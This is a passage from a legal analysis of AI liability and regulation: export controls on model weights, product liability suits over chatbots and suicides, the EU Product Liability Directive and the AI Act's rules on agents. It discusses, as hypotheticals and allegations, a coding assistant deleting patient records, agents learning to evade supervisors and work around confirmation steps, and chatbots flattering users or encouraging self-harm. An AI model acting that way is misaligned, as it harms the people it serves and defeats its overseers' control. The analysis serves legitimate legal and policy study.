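The FTC did not have to show that a face or a child's weight was still in the model, only that the company had used the data to make it. The reasoning resembles that for taking away the profits of a fraud, because a company that kept the model would keep most of what it gained from the data. The FTC's approach avoids the argument between Hamburg and the Board. In Europe, by contrast, making a model anonymous can free later users from the consequences of unlawful training.

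These cases are weak precedents for large language models. The companies settled, so no judge had to rule on a challenge to the remedy, and their models were specialized. Destroying a model that hundreds of millions of people use would be much harder to defend as proportionate if only a small part of its training data was unlawful.

### Weights as an export

Export law governs who can obtain the file. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the weights of some models under export control. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains that the rule covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken at least 10^26 computing operations. Companies needed permission to send such weights to many countries, with an exception for firms based in the United States and certain allied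 countries. The rule also covered some weights made abroad with American chips, and set security conditions for storage. It exempted models whose weights anyone could already download, which export controls can do little to restrict, and closed models weaker than the best publicly available ones.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and told officials not to enforce it. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* noted that the text of the regulations would not change until the government published a formal notice.

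On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and restricted access to two running models. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. An "is informed" letter like this one binds a single company immediately, without the public consultation normally needed for a new rule. Commerce had regularly used such letters to restrict chip sales to China. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

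On 26 June a second letter let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and the models returned on 1 July. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

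The order's legal basis is doubtful because a customer who uses a model online never receives the weights. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can count as an export, but only if it is "released" to that person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* draws a comparison with ordinary software. The regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though an expert could laboriously work out its source code. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories have copied American models' abilities by collecting their answers in bulk, but the software comparison weakens that reply too. Mayer Brown adds that BIS advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over such access.

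On 23 June a customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order. Commerce withdrew the restrictions a week later, so the court may never rule on the point.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the weights the cleanest fit for export law because they are the technology itself. But a control on the weights alone would not have covered ordinary users, since the weights never left Anthropic's servers. It would mainly have affected foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. He also sees an argument for treating dangerous answers, such as instructions that help someone carry out a cyberattack, as controlled technology. That would bring the law closer to what worried the government, but the government would have to judge answers one by one.

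### What the file cannot tell an inspector

In June, the government was concerned about Fable's behavior, believing that users could get around its safeguards and obtain help with cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the demonstration Anthropic saw as finding a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Deciding who was right requires testing how the model responds to particular requests. A user's nationality doesn't help settle this, because an American using the same trick would get the same help.

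Treating a model as stored data gives regulators the right powers for dealing with stolen weights or leaked medical histories. A regulator can ask where the training data came from, who has a copy of the weights, how they protect it and what an attacker could extract. It can also order a company to delete the file or keep it in the country without first settling whether the model is intelligent.

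The coding assistant could have deleted the hospital's allergy table even if the developer had met regulators' demands to train the model lawfully, keep the weights secure and make sure that nobody could extract a patient's name from them. Data protection law does cover the deletion, because the hospital has a duty to protect patient records from accidental destruction, but the relevant data is the allergy table, not the model.

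## Is an AI model a product when it injures someone?

Data protection law can fault the hospital for losing its allergy table, but the patient who received the wrong drug wants compensation for her injury. One way to seek it is through product liability law, which often holds the maker strictly liable. But before a court looks for a defect, it must accept that the thing in question is a product. Nobody disputes that ladders and cars are products, but software that produces words is harder to classify because American courts have long refused to treat information as a product.

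### Mushroom guides and flight charts

In 1988 two mushroom hunters became critically ill and needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what was safe to eat. They sued the American publisher, which had neither written nor edited the book. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against them under California law. It reasoned that the ideas in a book are not a product, though the paper and print may be. On that reasoning, a reader poisoned by toxic ink could still bring a product claim.

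The court also worried that some authors would stop writing about anything a reader might act on if they had to pay for every injury that followed from a mistake, however careful they had been. The judges accepted that strict liability also discourages new physical goods, but thought that loss easier to bear. They refused to make an exception for how-to books about dangerous activities, because they saw no clear line between those and books on how to live well.

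The mushroom hunters had a stronger argument based on flight charts. Several courts, including the Ninth Circuit itself, had held that aeronautical charts are products, even though they too are printed information. In one California case, the chart had omitted the highest land around an airfield. The judges in *Winter* answered that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, while the mushroom guide was more like a book about how to use a compass. A compass manufacturer can be liable if the compass malfunctions and leads its owner over a cliff, as well as if it explodes in someone's hand. The judges suggested in passing that another such tool might be "software that fails to yield the result for which it was designed".

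The distinction between a book and an instrument is less clear than the court made it look, since someone standing in a wood with a field guide also uses it as an instrument. A chatbot fits both categories. It produces words, including stories and opinions, but no author wrote the particular sentence that misled the user, so strict liability would not deter an author from speaking. In one conversation, the same person may use it like a compass, by asking for a safe dose of a medicine, and like a novel, by asking for a ghost story.

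The hospital's coding assistant is an easier case because it deletes the allergy table by running a command, without anyone having to read or believe its output. AI agents therefore fit the product classification better than chatbots, although most court disputes so far have been about chatbots.

### When is a design defective?

A product has a manufacturing defect if one unit departs from its intended design, like a car that left the factory without a bolt. That rarely describes an AI model, because every customer of the same version uses the same weights. Most complaints therefore concern the design, and American states use two main tests to decide whether a design is defective.

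Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. The risk-utility test compares the dangers of the design with its benefits. In many states the plaintiff must also show a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer version the maker could have built at an acceptable cost without making the product much less useful. Florida's Supreme Court reaffirmed the expectations test in 2015. California plaintiffs can use either test, but the expectations test applies only to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. Under California's risk-utility test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused her injury, the maker has to justify the design.

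Suppose a teenager spends months talking to a companion chatbot, tells it that he wants to die, and receives replies that encourage him. The expectations test favors his family, because hardly any parent expects an app to do that, and a jury needs no engineer to explain why. The developer might answer that people have no settled expectations of such new technology, or that the app displayed a notice saying its characters were fictional. Oddly, the family's claim also becomes weaker as more people learn that chatbots can give dangerous replies, because people then expect less safety.

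Under the risk-utility test, the family would have to say what the developer should have built instead. The chatbot could have dropped its fictional character at the first mention of suicide, displayed a crisis line, ended the session or alerted a parent. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users discuss suicide with it each week. A detector that caught all of them but wrongly flagged 1% of other users would flag about 8 million people by mistake, so only about one flag in eight would be correct.

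Whether these false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If the chatbot only displays a telephone number, false alarms do little harm, and a developer that left the detector out would struggle to defend its design. If the system cuts people off or calls the police, false alarms do real harm to people such as a novelist working on a sad chapter or someone who has no one else to talk to. A plaintiff therefore has a stronger case when proposing a modest safeguard than a drastic one.

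The family must still prove that the safer design would probably have prevented the death. The teenager may have been ill before he used the app. Because the software's output is partly random, an expert also cannot simply rerun the conversation to see how a safer version would have answered. Law360's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), written from the defense side, lists causation and feasible alternative design among the principles that still limit these suits.

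A family can also bring a strict liability claim that the developer failed to warn of a risk, though what the maker knew can still matter. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), the California Supreme Court allowed a manufacturer to defend itself by showing that nobody could have known of the risk when it sold the product. A chatbot company that counts its users' conversations about suicide will find that defense hard to use for this risk.

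### The Character.AI ruling

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he started using Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters, including figures from *Game of Thrones*. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became dependent on the app and withdrew from his family. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the characters. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

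In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, partly on the grounds that their app was a service and not a product. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the plaintiff's claims proceed. At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the app caused the death she sued over.

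Judge Anne Conway relied on earlier cases that separated an app from the ideas in it. In one, a person hit by a Lyft driver blamed Lyft's app for distracting the driver, and a Florida court treated the app as a product. Some of Garcia's allegations concerned content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Others concerned design: the app did not check ages, had no way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent material, and had its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. Conway held that the app was a product for claims that arose from its defects rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

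She added that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. That makes the separation less strict than it sounds, because a plaintiff can challenge harmful words by suing over the feature that allowed them. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on his blog, law professor Eric Goldman called the separation illusory. He argued that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that design choices are themselves expression.

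His objection works well against the claim about stuttering, which is part of how the characters speak. It works less well against the claim about age checks, which a court can assess without judging anything the characters say. Goldman also argued that the Constitution bars the government from requiring age checks online, so their absence cannot be a defect. A month later, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites. The ruling undermines his argument but does not settle whether the government can require them for chatbots.

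The companies' other main defense was the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Conway agreed that they could invoke their users' right to receive speech. But she was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech, because the companies had compared it to video games and social media without explaining why words assembled by a language model express anything. She drew on a Supreme Court justice's suggestion that a platform may not be making an expressive choice of its own when it leaves decisions to an AI.

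A post on Goldman's blog replied that strings of words are plainly speech, and that the real difficulty is identifying the speaker. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argued that the judge was wrong. Their argument is the stronger one as a matter of ordinary language, and a later court could well agree. That would not end every claim, since publishers can be liable for libel even when what they publish is clearly speech.

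Conway treated the app as a product but did not decide whether the underlying model is one. She came closest to that question when she let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the model and that building the model into the app made the app defective. Goldman warned that allowing this claim could expose any company that supplies a language model to strict liability for whatever other firms build with it.

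In January 2026 Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle the case. JURIST reported that the court dismissed it and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the suit. The companies also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The court papers did not disclose the terms, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). No jury decided whether the app was defective, and other courts are free to disagree with Conway.

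### The suits against OpenAI

The larger litigation is in California, where a judge coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI before one court in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarizes a motion that described eight of the cases, five of which concern the deaths of people aged between 16 and 48.

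One of the coordinated cases concerns Zane Shamblin, who was 23. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) says the complaint attributes his mental illness and suicide to ChatGPT after its upgrade to the GPT-4o model. Focusing on an upgrade helps the plaintiffs under the risk-utility test because, if they can show that the previous version was safer, they already have an alternative design that OpenAI had built and sold.

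The complaint in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026) claims strict liability for a defective design and for missing warnings, and repeats both claims under negligence. The negligence claims can survive even if the judge decides that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product.

Neither the name of the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) nor two rulings from that year settle whether ChatGPT is a product. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in the San Francisco proceeding, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In April, the judge in a separate federal wrongful death case refused to wait for the state courts, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

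On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. The main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI deceived parents and other users by telling them its products were safe when they were harmful. The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent and of making its models flatter users to keep them talking. Florida had brought a similar suit in June.

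The deception charge does not depend on whether the model is classified as a product, because a company can mislead customers about a service too. It is easier to prove what OpenAI advertised than how a model affected someone's mind. The suits also include allegations about "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes or act against their users' intentions, and Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. No court has ruled on these allegations.

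In the same week, families and former users filed four more private suits in San Francisco. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, says that one concerns a 15-year-old who died after three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. His family says the chatbot convinced him that life was suffering. This claim will test the line in *Winter* more severely than a claim about a missing age check, because books of philosophy contain the same idea. The lawyers argue that ChatGPT differs from a book because OpenAI designed it to keep a child engaged.

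### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) classifies software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Its preamble specifically includes AI systems. The directive covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and governments have until that date to write it into national law. Older products remain under a 1985 directive, and lawyers have disagreed about whether that directive covers software.

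The preamble also excludes information from what counts as a product, such as the content of e-books and media files, and mere source code. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in 2021, when it held that bad advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. A chatbot that gave the same advice would be a harder case, which the directive does not resolve. The chatbot is software and therefore a product, but its developer could argue that the claim is really about information. The injured user could reply that a program for answering questions is defective if its answers injure people.

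A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable uses, the needs of the people a product is meant for, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for harm from that behavior. A company also can't avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose later if the cause was an update, or the lack of a safety update, within its control. This rule suits AI products, which developers often change after customers have started using them.

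Victims of complicated products often cannot prove what went wrong, so the directive helps them with evidence. A claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant material, within limits that protect trade secrets. The patient could ask for the assistant's command logs and the developer's safety tests. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

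- the company fails to disclose the evidence as required;
- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage.

If the defect is established and the harm is of a kind that typically follows from it, the court presumes causation too. If technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company may rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, though member states may remove that defense.

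Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. If an AI agent erased somebody's family photographs, that person could claim the cost of restoring them. The hospital could not claim for its allergy table, but the patient could claim for the injury that followed. Lost profits, discrimination and invasions of privacy do not trigger liability on their own.

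The company behind the coding assistant would be the manufacturer, and the developer of a defective model inside it could also be liable, as the maker of a component. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. If a firm builds such software into a product it sells, the firm is liable, but the volunteers who wrote the software are not. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a large company that gives away model weights, because the free release may serve its business.

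The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier in fault-based claims to prove that a careless act had led to an AI system's output. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A patient who sues the hospital for carelessly deploying the assistant, rather than suing the company that made it, will therefore have to rely on national rules of evidence.

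### The case for treating AI agents as products

Maarten Herbosch, a law professor at KU Leuven, makes an economic argument for treating AI models as products. Developers are better placed to prevent harm because they choose the training data, design and safeguards, none of which a patient can inspect. They can also spread the cost of accidents over all their customers through the price. In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), Herbosch concludes that AI agents mostly resemble traditional products, and that the law needs adjustments more than a new system.

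He does not want developers to pay for everything. A doctor who knows a tool's error rate and follows it blindly should bear some responsibility, because the doctor could easily have been more careful. Developers should tell users enough about the risks for them to take that care.

Unpredictability does not rule out the comparison either, since courts already deal with it in medicine. If a doctor fails to give a treatment that works only sometimes, nobody can know whether it would have saved the patient. Some courts award damages in proportion to the lost chance. If proper safeguards would have prevented 40% of accidents like the allergy case, and the patient's losses were $1 million, she would receive $400,000. She would get nothing under the ordinary rule, which requires proof that the safeguards would more likely than not have prevented her injury.

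Herbosch thinks existing product law is too weak in one respect. Most harmful outputs result from training, so courts will treat them as design defects and often apply the risk-utility test, which brings back questions of reasonableness. In a shorter essay, *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025), he suggests treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect, for which liability is strict, and compares it to bad steel in a bridge. But a court can check steel against a specification, and training data usually has none. A judge would first have to decide what counts as adequate data, and would probably ask what a reasonable developer would have used.

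Two American proposals would write the classification into statute. One is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the bill would define AI systems as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue developers under federal law. Deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. Developers could not use contracts to limit their liability unreasonably.

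The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a model bill for states in July 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) proposes that the most powerful models count as products and that their developers count as the manufacturers. A developer could never defend itself by saying that the model "acted on its own". Courts would judge defects partly by whether the developer had provided for human control, followed safety and security protocols and tested the model rigorously before release. (The bill would also rule out legal personhood for AI.)

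Unlike the AI LEAD Act, the model bill covers only general-purpose models trained with 10^26 computing operations that could cause death, serious injury or disruption of critical infrastructure if left uncontrolled. This spares small firms and universities, but it also excludes companion chatbots that run on smaller models. A family suing over what such a chatbot told their teenager would have to rely on existing state law, with the uncertainty that the bill is meant to remove.

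JURIST quotes John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, who opposes strict liability for AI. He argues that courts see the people a system harms but not the many it helps, so they may discourage systems that are beneficial overall. This is a serious objection to making developers pay for every injury, but it has less force against the risk-utility test, which lets the developer present the benefits of its design.

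### Where the comparison with products breaks down

Goldman's blog argues that product liability covers goods and that online services are never goods. Europe has avoided this problem by defining online software as a product, but American courts still have to resolve it. A chatbot that does a professional's work may also need to be judged by a professional's standard. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy say that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her medication, and that this was practicing medicine without a license. A court could more naturally compare that schedule with a competent doctor's advice than with an alternative chatbot design.

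A chatbot's many uses also make it hard to compare with a safer design. A jury can weigh a ladder against a safer one because a ladder has one main purpose. People use the same chatbot for poems, tax questions and computer code, and a safeguard that helps one user may hinder another. But product law covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and developers can learn from their own records what people do. This objection to liability is therefore weak for dangers that developers see every week and much stronger for rare ones. OpenAI makes a similar argument in a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's claim that it could not have known what the gunman planned.

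Some models never reach a customer. American strict liability applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products. If a laboratory tests an agent internally and the agent damages another company's servers, the laboratory has distributed nothing, and the victim will probably need a different claim. The European directive also covers products that a business makes for its own use and puts into service, but it would not compensate the other company, since only individuals can claim.

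The hardest objection concerns behavior that nobody specified. Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google, sued by a father over his son's suicide, argues that the changing outputs of chatbots are not suitable targets for product liability. But a drug company can be liable for side effects that no chemist intended, so the fact that no engineer wrote the harmful sentence does not by itself rule out liability. Developers decide how to train a model, what to test and what the finished system may do without permission. The patient could show that the coding assistant deleted records without asking for confirmation, and that a confirmation step would have cost almost nothing. She would not have to explain why it deleted that table.

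Her case becomes much harder if the developer had done all of this and the assistant still got around its narrow permissions and confirmation step in a way that no test had revealed. Her expert might be unable to name a better design, because retraining the model to remove one behavior can introduce another, and she could well lose under the risk-utility test. In Europe she could argue that the developer is liable because it built a product capable of unexpected behavior. The developer would reply that nobody could have discovered the defect, and the court would have to decide whether the defect was this particular workaround or the well-known tendency of AI agents to find workarounds.

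## How does the EU AI Act classify AI that acts on its own?

The Product Liability Directive compensates people after a defective product injures them. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, aims mainly to prevent such injuries by placing duties on the companies that build and use AI systems. Its strictest duties depend on what a system is for. For example, it lightly regulates an AI agent that books business trips but heavily regulates one that screens job applicants, even if both run on the same language model and have equal freedom to act.

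### A product law that mentions autonomy

The Act belongs to a family of EU product safety laws that also cover toys, medical devices, radio equipment and pressure vessels, and Nannini and colleagues trace how much it borrows from them. A company's duties generally begin when it places a system "on the market" or puts it "into service". For the riskier systems, the company must check its product against the legal requirements (a "conformity assessment") and attach the CE mark, which is also used on toys. Under the Act, the word "product" in the EU's market surveillance rules includes AI systems.

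Both agents meet every part of the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1). The system must be machine-based and "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which covers the booking agent whether it asks for approval of every payment or arranges a whole trip alone. *Mind The Gap* (2026) calls the wording a misunderstanding, arguing that an agent's autonomy is not a "level" or a slider. That criticism is weak, because Chan and colleagues also treat agency as a matter of degree, and the broad wording stops a company from escaping the Act by adding a confirmation button.

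Under the Act's definition, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" means that a system that never changes can also qualify. Nannini and colleagues think the phrase covers an agent that adjusts during a conversation or builds up a memory, such as a booking agent that remembers that its user dislikes early flights.

The system must also have "explicit or implicit objectives". A request to reach Lisbon by Tuesday for under €300 is explicit. An implicit objective might be an unwritten preference that the screening agent learned from past hiring decisions. The system must infer from its input how to generate outputs, which excludes software that only follows fixed rules, such as a program that rejects every applicant without a driving license. An agent that reads a CV and estimates how well the applicant would do the job meets this requirement.

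Finally, the outputs must be able to influence "physical or virtual environments". The Act's examples of outputs are predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. Actions aren't among them, but the list isn't exhaustive, and a paid hotel reservation changes something outside the program.

This definition doesn't distinguish agents from other AI. A spam filter can also meet it, because it has an objective, makes inferences and works without anyone's approval.

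The Act has separate rules for the language model underneath the two agents. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform many different tasks. Its developer must give technical documentation to the firms that build on it, comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The definition does not mention autonomy, but the European Commission can consider it when deciding which models need stricter rules.

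### The use determines how strict the rules are

An AI system can count as high-risk in two ways. It may be a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. Or it may serve a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The screening agent is high-risk because Annex III includes recruitment. The company that sells the booking agent mainly has to follow transparency rules, since booking trips isn't a listed use.

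A company cannot easily avoid the high-risk category by leaving the final decision to a person. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that a hiring system can be high-risk even if a recruiter formally makes every decision, provided that its output heavily influences who advances. Splitting the work among several agents doesn't help either. Suppose one agent reads CVs, another searches the web for the applicants and a third ranks them. Pinsent Masons reports that, under the Commission's draft, the company has to assess components that jointly influence a decision as one system. Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, notes that the principle extends to agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

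The hospital's coding assistant shows the drawback of sorting systems by use. The Act's rules on risk management, logs and human oversight would not normally apply to the assistant, even though it deleted the allergy table, because repairing ordinary hospital software is not an Annex III use. The rules might apply if the assistant were part of a medical device.

Other EU laws don't fully make up for this. Nannini and colleagues note that the Cyber Resilience Act imposes security duties on software, but these cover attacks and unauthorized access, and the assistant did its damage without being attacked. General product safety law probably does not cover software sold on its own. They conclude that no EU law requires such agents to be safe for people in normal operation before they can be sold. This is a serious gap for the AI Act, which defines AI partly by its autonomy.

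### The Commission's position on agents

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that the Act's existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are "sufficient to cover" agents, which are not a separate category. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and, because it has an interface, is usually an AI system too. The Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people therefore apply even to agents that are not high-risk.

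The Commission adds that its thinking on agents is "only preliminary at this stage". It kept that caveat when it updated the page to reflect dates that legislators changed in 2026. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has invited bids for work on testing the safety and security of agents.

A general-purpose model's autonomy can change its developer's duties. The Act sets stricter rules for models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, but the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Annex XIII lists the criteria, and the Commission states that a model's level of autonomy or its use of tools can be decisive. A smaller model could therefore face the stricter rules if it operates other software unusually well.

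Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, test them against deliberate attacks, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Commission counts "loss of control" among these risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how to comply. On agents, the Commission cites parts of the code that direct developers to consider whether a model can operate autonomously and plan far ahead, which tools it can use, how much human oversight it has and how it interacts with other AI systems. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code.

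These duties come closest to regulating goal-directed behavior itself. But they apply to whoever supplies the model, and only a few models are powerful enough to trigger them. A small company does not take on the model developer's duties merely by turning such a model into an agent.

### Telling people that they are dealing with an agent

Transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give a non-binding interpretation of these rules. The Commission approved the content of the guidelines on 20 July. According to DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026), the guidelines cover agents that make bookings, handle correspondence, negotiate contracts or buy things. Such an agent must disclose that it is an AI and who it is acting for. If the booking agent emails a small hotel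 about a late arrival, the hotelier should learn both facts from the message.

A developer often cannot predict whether its agent will meet a person or another program. In that case, the developer should build disclosure into the agent's architecture for every situation where contact with a person is reasonably likely, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026). A breach can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

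Notice is not required when the use of AI is obvious. This exception is narrow under the guidelines, but a coding assistant available only to professional developers may qualify. The hospital's assistant might then require no notice to its users.

Developers must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. For agents, this requirement covers content people will perceive but not intermediate reasoning that no human is meant to see. This exemption applies only to marking, so high-risk agents must still keep logs.

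### The duties for a high-risk agent, and when they start

Suppose a software company sells the screening agent to the hospital, which uses it to hire nurses. Article 9 requires the company to look for and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, for as long as the system is in use. For example, the agent might learn to prefer applicants without career breaks, which would put many mothers at a disadvantage. Nannini and colleagues report that a draft technical standard also requires the company to consider the agent's autonomy.

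Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, so that someone can later trace how a problem arose. The hospital must generally keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. They must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, override its decisions and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. They also need to be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

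Under Article 26, the hospital must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. If the hospital finds a serious problem, it must tell the company.

Before selling the agent, the company carries out a conformity assessment. For a hiring system, it does this without an outside inspector, and it must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". It must also monitor the agent's performance after the sale and report serious incidents to the national authorities, normally within 15 days.

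None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026 for Annex III uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, for regulated products. *AI Act State of Play* (Kerr-Shaw, Simon and colleagues, 2026) gives lifts as an example of these products.

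The high-risk rules don't apply to systems sold before the cut-off date unless their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This gives companies some reason to release a screening agent early and redesign it as little as possible.

### Can anyone oversee an agent that works this fast?

Suppose the screening agent rejects 2,000 applicants overnight. A recruiter who spent three minutes checking each rejection would need 100 hours, so in practice she will check a sample or approve the whole list unread. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

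Nannini and colleagues are more hopeful. They accept that a person can review some actions afterward, but they want someone to be able to step in before an agent takes an irreversible action that would leave an unacceptable risk. Their examples of irreversible actions include payments, emails to outsiders and changes to a live database. To limit delays, the software would pause only the steps that depend on the pending decision. The screening agent could hold its rejection letters for the recruiter while it kept arranging interviews.

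A harder problem is that an agent may learn to get around its supervisors. Nannini and colleagues explain that it could learn this from examples in its training text or from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. If evading a check sometimes led to a better score, training would have encouraged the evasion. The agent might then ignore an instruction such as "do not delete files". Nannini and colleagues want software outside the model to enforce least privilege, the rule that Narayanan and Kapoor also favor, so that the agent has no delete command.

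*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that only reacting to what an agent has done has structural limits. It proposes specifying the agent's permitted behavior in advance, monitoring the agent while it runs and inspecting the results. The Act seems compatible with this approach. Article 14 lets a developer build oversight measures into the system, and a passage of the preamble reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* calls, where appropriate, for built-in constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself".

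So the text of Article 14 is less of an obstacle than its critics suggest. The danger is that companies will comply only formally, by giving one recruiter a stop button and 2,000 decisions to approve. Nannini and colleagues cite a legal analysis that calls such a person a "liability sponge", who takes the blame for failures that nobody in that position could have prevented.

### An intended purpose for a general assistant

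Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines by the developer's instructions, advertising and technical documents. *Mind The Gap* calls this reliance on a static purpose the Act's foundational flaw, because agents find new and unprogrammed ways to reach an objective.

This objection is mistaken about the screening agent, because a new method doesn't change the agent's purpose. If the agent invents a new way to check references, it is still screening applicants, and the hiring rules still apply. The objection is much stronger for a general assistant that a company advertises as able to do any office task, because the same assistant might book a trip and then rank applicants.

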